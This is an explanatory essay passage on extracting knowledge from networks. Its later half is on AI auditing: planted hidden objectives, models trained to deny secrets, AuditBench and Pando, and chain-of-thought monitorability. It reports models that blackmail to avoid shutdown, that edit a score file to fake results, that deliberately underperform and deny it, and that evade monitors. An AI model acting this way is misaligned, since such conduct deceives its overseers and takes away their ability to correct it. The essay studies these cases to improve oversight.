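- **Teachability:** They found other positions that fitted each concept and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They kept a concept only if this helped the student with new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
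- **Novelty:** They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in the network's activations, first using AlphaZero's own games and then using games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both stages. The novelty test is indirect because it measures whether a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, and a grandmaster could know an idea that rarely appears in human games.

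Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
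| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, out of about four.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so differences in their improvement could come from the concepts or from the players. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two tests made it less likely that the second was easier, but four puzzles per test are too few to rule that out. The grandmasters might also have learned only to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues consider this less likely in players who already search for unusual ideas. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help settle the question. In the experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which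 included such a comparison, students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random ones.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen several moves later and still have the better position. The sacrifice would lose without that pawn move. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmasters were unfamiliar with combinations like this one.

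The researchers couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common. They offered descriptions but warned that these might miss part of the idea. The grandmasters received only positions and moves, without the descriptions. They may therefore have learned a skill they can apply in a game but not fully explain. The concept may have been as implicit in the grandmasters as in AlphaZero, by the test of verbal report.

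Other concepts may be much harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess-playing transformer with 270 million weights. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, which would fit the large share of AlphaZero's candidate concepts that failed the teachability test. But low accuracy can also mean that researchers looked for the wrong version of a concept, as happened with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT.

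### Building the separation in

Extraction would be unnecessary if a network stored its knowledge in a usable form from the start. Training a network with mostly zero weights makes its internal computations easier to understand. A concept bottleneck instead makes the network express its intermediate results as concepts that people have named. One part of the network might take a photograph of a bird and output scores for "red beak" and "striped wings". A second part then predicts the species from those scores alone. If the "red beak" score is wrong, a person can correct it and get a new prediction.

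The problem is leakage, in which the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are supposed to represent. Suppose two species both have red beaks and striped wings. Nobody could tell them apart from those two facts, so a guess would be right half the time. But the first part of the network could give "red beak" a score of 0.98 for one species and 0.92 for the other, and the second part could learn to tell them apart using a cutoff of 0.95. The network would then get every answer right, even though a person would read both scores as "yes".

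Leakage also makes corrections misleading. If someone sets the score to 1 because the beak is clearly red, the network will always choose the first species. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage, but accuracy then falls back to 50% unless the designers add a concept that distinguishes the birds. The original network's high accuracy came partly from knowledge that the named concepts didn't express. Designers can check for leakage by training the second part on only the true concept values. If the full network does much better, its scores probably contain extra information.

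The usual way to move facts out of a language model is to give it an external store. The simplest version searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. The model can then use a fact it never learned, often in either direction (from A to B or from B to A). But long prompts take more compute, and models don't use all parts of them equally well.

Other systems supply facts in a more compact form. Gao and colleagues describe KBLaM, which turns each triple into a key vector and a value vector that the model's attention can read directly. It added more than 10,000 triples to a model with 8 billion weights. AtlasKV, from 2026, extends the idea to about a billion triples using less than 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. People can't read the vectors, so they still need the original triples to check and correct the facts.

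Doc-to-LoRA, also from 2026, turns a whole document into an adapter. This saves space in the prompt, but the document's facts then compete with what the model learned in training. In one set of tests that Gao and colleagues cite, accuracy on facts that contradicted the model's training fell from 68% to 16% as the model's prior knowledge became stronger. Text in the prompt can also conflict with the weights. Models often follow a coherent passage that contradicts their training, but when the prompt contains evidence on both sides, they tend to favour the evidence that agrees with their training.

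Facts are easier to edit in an external store than in a network's weights. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris in a database doesn't affect the records for other towers, whereas making the same change to the weights with ROME can alter what the model says about them. But the database edit doesn't automatically update related records. If another entry says that visitors to Seattle can go up the Space Needle, someone has to find and correct it. The model might also ignore the new record and answer from its weights. Changing the record and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test for this than showing the record beside the answer, because the model may not have used the record shown.

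Deletion is harder, because removing a record from the store removes only one copy of the fact. If the training text also contained the fact, the model may still produce it from its weights. To make deletion reliable, developers would have to keep the fact out of the weights while still teaching the model enough language to find and use the record. The fact will also remain in any answers that included it and that people saved before the deletion.

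### A shared store for many systems

Gao and colleagues propose a knowledge layer shared by different models. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, would add what they learn to this layer. The layer would combine and revise these contributions, and agents built on other models could use the results. A company that replaced its model would then keep what the old one had learned. Access could be restricted so that agents could share some knowledge without sharing a customer's private data.

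The hard part is processing records after they are added and before they are used. Suppose ten agents read the same faulty report and each records its main claim. A simple system might merge the ten records and mark the claim as well supported. Gao and colleagues would count the report as one source. They would also require the merged record to keep the claim's conditions and exceptions, and the system to flag every conclusion that depended on the report if it were retracted.

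Building and maintaining a store of knowledge takes money and labour. Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, took a large investment and remained incomplete, and Wikidata depends on continuing work by volunteers. Language models can now write records much more cheaply, as GPTKB shows, but they also produce duplicates and errors faster than people can check them. Searches can also fail. ChatGPT scored 40.1% on one test of turning questions into database queries, and an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 21.3% on another. Newer models probably do better, but even a correct query can't find a missing record and will count a duplicate twice.

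A capable agent might not need the layer. It could answer each question by searching the raw documents and logs and writing code to analyse them. Gao and colleagues accept that this may work just as well for a single task, and propose it as the baseline that a shared layer has to beat with the same model and budget. They expect the layer to help mainly when many agents need the same knowledge, when facts change, or when a new model replaces an old one. They propose a research plan and don't report results from this comparison.

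They also don't want to write everything down, because they consider implicit knowledge indispensable for perception, fluent writing and quick pattern recognition. Replacing a face-recognition network with a rule as long as its weights would be pointless, because nobody could check the rule. Even general knowledge that people can easily put into words may not need a separate record. A language model's weights already encode the usual stages of planning a wedding, for example, but someone has to record which caterer a particular couple has rejected.

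An explicit rule can also make performance worse if it is simpler than the skill it is meant to describe. Karmiloff-Smith's block-balancing children did worse when they followed their theory than when they relied on feel. A company could make the same mistake by replacing a good network with an incomplete set of rules. It would often be safer to keep the network and check its output against the written rules, with people looking into the cases where the two disagree.

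## What extracted knowledge adds to the auditing of AI models

Checking a network's output against written rules works only when the output shows that something has gone wrong. A model may act on a fact that its answers leave out, such as an exploitable flaw in the test it is taking. An auditor, a person or program that examines a model for unwanted behaviour, then needs another way to find out what the model knows. Probes, lenses and decoders might provide one, but an auditor can also question the model more inventively. Researchers have compared the two approaches on models with planted secrets, and questioning has usually done better.

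### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. It carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people.

Some plans for guarding a diamond are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture could produce the same video as one that keeps the thief out. But to predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, a model must represent the tampering in some form. Getting a model to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

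The obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, and the hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
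- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would answer as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

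The reporters give different answers only in the last case, where people can't supply the right answer. If someone labels such a case "yes" by mistake, training will favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues judge a training method by its worst case, so they reject it if they find one plausible counterexample. Their argument shows that training on easy questions can't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often such training would produce a dishonest one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator's answers depend on things the video doesn't show. But a human simulator could vary its answers without becoming more honest, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

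Probes for truth face the same difficulty if researchers train them only on questions that people can answer. In auditing experiments, researchers avoid this difficulty by planting the knowledge in the model, so they know what an auditor should find.

### Hidden objectives and secret facts

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The language model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal this objective from users. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Some could only send it text and read its replies (black-box access), while others could also examine its internals (white-box access).

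*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's concealed objective. This shows that an audit can uncover such an objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed. The same teams can't repeat the audit because they now know the objective. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

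Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, replaced the human teams with a small language model, which made it possible to run thousands of trials. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold".
- One followed an instruction that the prompt contained in encoded form, such as to reply in Polish.
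- One gave advice suited to either a man or a woman, without admitting that it knew the user's gender.

The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. When the models answered ordinary requests, readings from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same readings from the original models generally didn't help, so the useful information came from the training that planted the secret. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

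Black-box methods did best when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The researchers either wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, or had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal readings helped less, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, leaving no trace of it in the activations. No method worked well for the secret word, which the training had strongly suppressed.

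The way researchers plant a secret in a model can also make an auditing tool look more effective than it is. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made the internal methods look unrealistically effective on the secret word. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated text, much of these methods' advantage disappeared.

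### Benchmarks for auditing tools

AuditBench tests tools on a wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess. This gave 56 models.

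The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same techniques without the generated prompts did not improve the rate, because the agent rarely used them well.

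The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost no change |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

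White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But two of the tools that generated prompts succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

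A tool can also provide the right evidence without leading to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Other tools misled the agent. For example, changing the activations along a direction associated with honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

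These results may understate how much internal access can help, since a more capable agent might make better use of the same readings. But the planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations.

A white-box tool can appear useful only because the auditor didn't ask the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. For example, a model might receive ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it based on the year and colour. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one that named other facts, such as the price.

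The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues show that a tool can't increase even the best possible auditor's accuracy by more than:

√(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output *W* gives about a new decision *Y*, beyond what the auditor can learn from the earlier decisions *D*, the model's explanation *V* and the new case *X*. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. If *I* is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

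When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, methods that use gradients to estimate each fact's effect on the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues found that those other tools mostly showed which facts the model had read rather than which ones affected its decision. For example, if the car is red, "red" may be active in the network whether or not the rule mentions colour. The result fits the earlier finding that a probe can detect information the network doesn't use. The model had only two billion weights, but the auditor's task was also much easier than searching a large model for an unknown objective.

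Later studies also found that the benefit varies with the planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box methods helped an auditor identify racial bias in models trained for clinical tasks, but one of them made the auditor's results worse for age bias. The more often the bias was explicit in a model's outputs, the more often a black-box audit succeeded (correlation 0.79).

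*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers planted three objectives, including one to promote an invented dessert brand. They compared the altered models' activations with a reference set of features and looked for what those features did not account for. Suppressing the directions they found removed the planted behaviour completely without affecting the comparison cases. But the models were already pursuing the objectives in the conversations analysed, so an attentive reader of those conversations might also have noticed the objectives.

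All these benchmarks rely on behaviour that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour will also help with behaviour that emerges in ordinary training.

### What the Jacobian lens showed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also tried the Jacobian lens on some behaviour that no one had planted. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, "leverage" appeared in the readout as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared as it read about the shutdown. The readout also included "fake" and "fictional".

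These last two words suggested that the model recognised the scenario as a test. To see whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 related words and ran the scenario again:

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

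The model still refused to blackmail in most runs after the removal, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. An auditor could have learned from the written reasoning that the model usually suspected a test. The removal added evidence that this suspicion prevented some of the blackmail, which would have been hard to establish by asking the model.

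The lens also helped to interpret what models did in Anthropic's audits. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its reply. "Fake" and "injection" were prominent in the readout while it read the results, which suggests that it hadn't overlooked them. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as it wrote the false numbers.

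Anyone who checked the record of the model's actions could have seen the edit. The readout adds evidence that the model represented its action as dishonest, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But the lens outputs only words, so "manipulation" could come from a plan or from a worry about the plan.

The researchers then examined two models with known faults. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained one of them on documents about cheating in programming tasks and then on the tasks themselves, which also led to other kinds of misbehaviour. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were common in the readout at the start of this model's reply, but almost absent from a normal model's readout. They were already common before the model was trained on the tasks, when it had been trained only on the documents. The words may therefore partly reflect the content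 of the documents rather than an intention to cheat.

The other was the model from the audit by Marks and colleagues. The Jacobian lens often ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a model without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the objective, which suggests that the Jacobian lens can pick up traces the older method misses.

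The researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would need to notice "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". Each test also used only one normal model for comparison, so it doesn't show how often suspicious words appear in harmless models. Gurnee and colleagues propose the lens as a way to screen models for planted faults, but don't claim that it would reveal all harmful reasoning. Well-practised behaviour may produce no relevant words in the readout, as with the model that tracked line lengths without any number appearing there.

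### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text makes some of a model's knowledge readable without a probe or a lens. How much it reveals depends partly on whether the model needs to write it to do the task. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could compare two people's majors reliably only after writing both majors down, so a reader would see the facts behind the answer. When a model can do a task in its activations alone, the text can leave out what determined the answer.

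Cywiński and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Chen and colleagues found that models used information accidentally left in their prompts, such as the test cases for a programming problem, without disclosing that they had used it. Schoen and colleagues described a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a test and then denied it.

In the same year, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, as Gizmodo recounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how far the written reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a passage in *Astra is hard to monitor* from the system card, the longer technical report on the model. Another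 passage, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, puts Astra's monitorability significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter output doesn't fully explain the decline.

OpenAI tested Astra both under normal conditions and with instructions to evade monitoring. When given those instructions, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from the evasion tests. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The two results are compatible because monitorability concerns whether an overseer would notice misbehaviour, not how often it occurs.

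However, the decline makes some evidence of good behaviour harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI measures how often a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that this measure counts only reasoning the model writes down. A lower count could mean that the model reasons this way less often, or only that it writes less of it down.

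OpenAI also says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The review *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes how much confidence the evidence justifies. Failing to find hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than finding it would be, because it depends on how good the search was.

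OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning. White-box tools are one candidate, but their gains in AuditBench and Pando were small and inconsistent, which suggests that they can't yet replace reading the model's reasoning.

Auditors may need extracted knowledge more as model designs change. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers more than once. In principle, this lets a model complete more steps before it has to write anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged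 OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.
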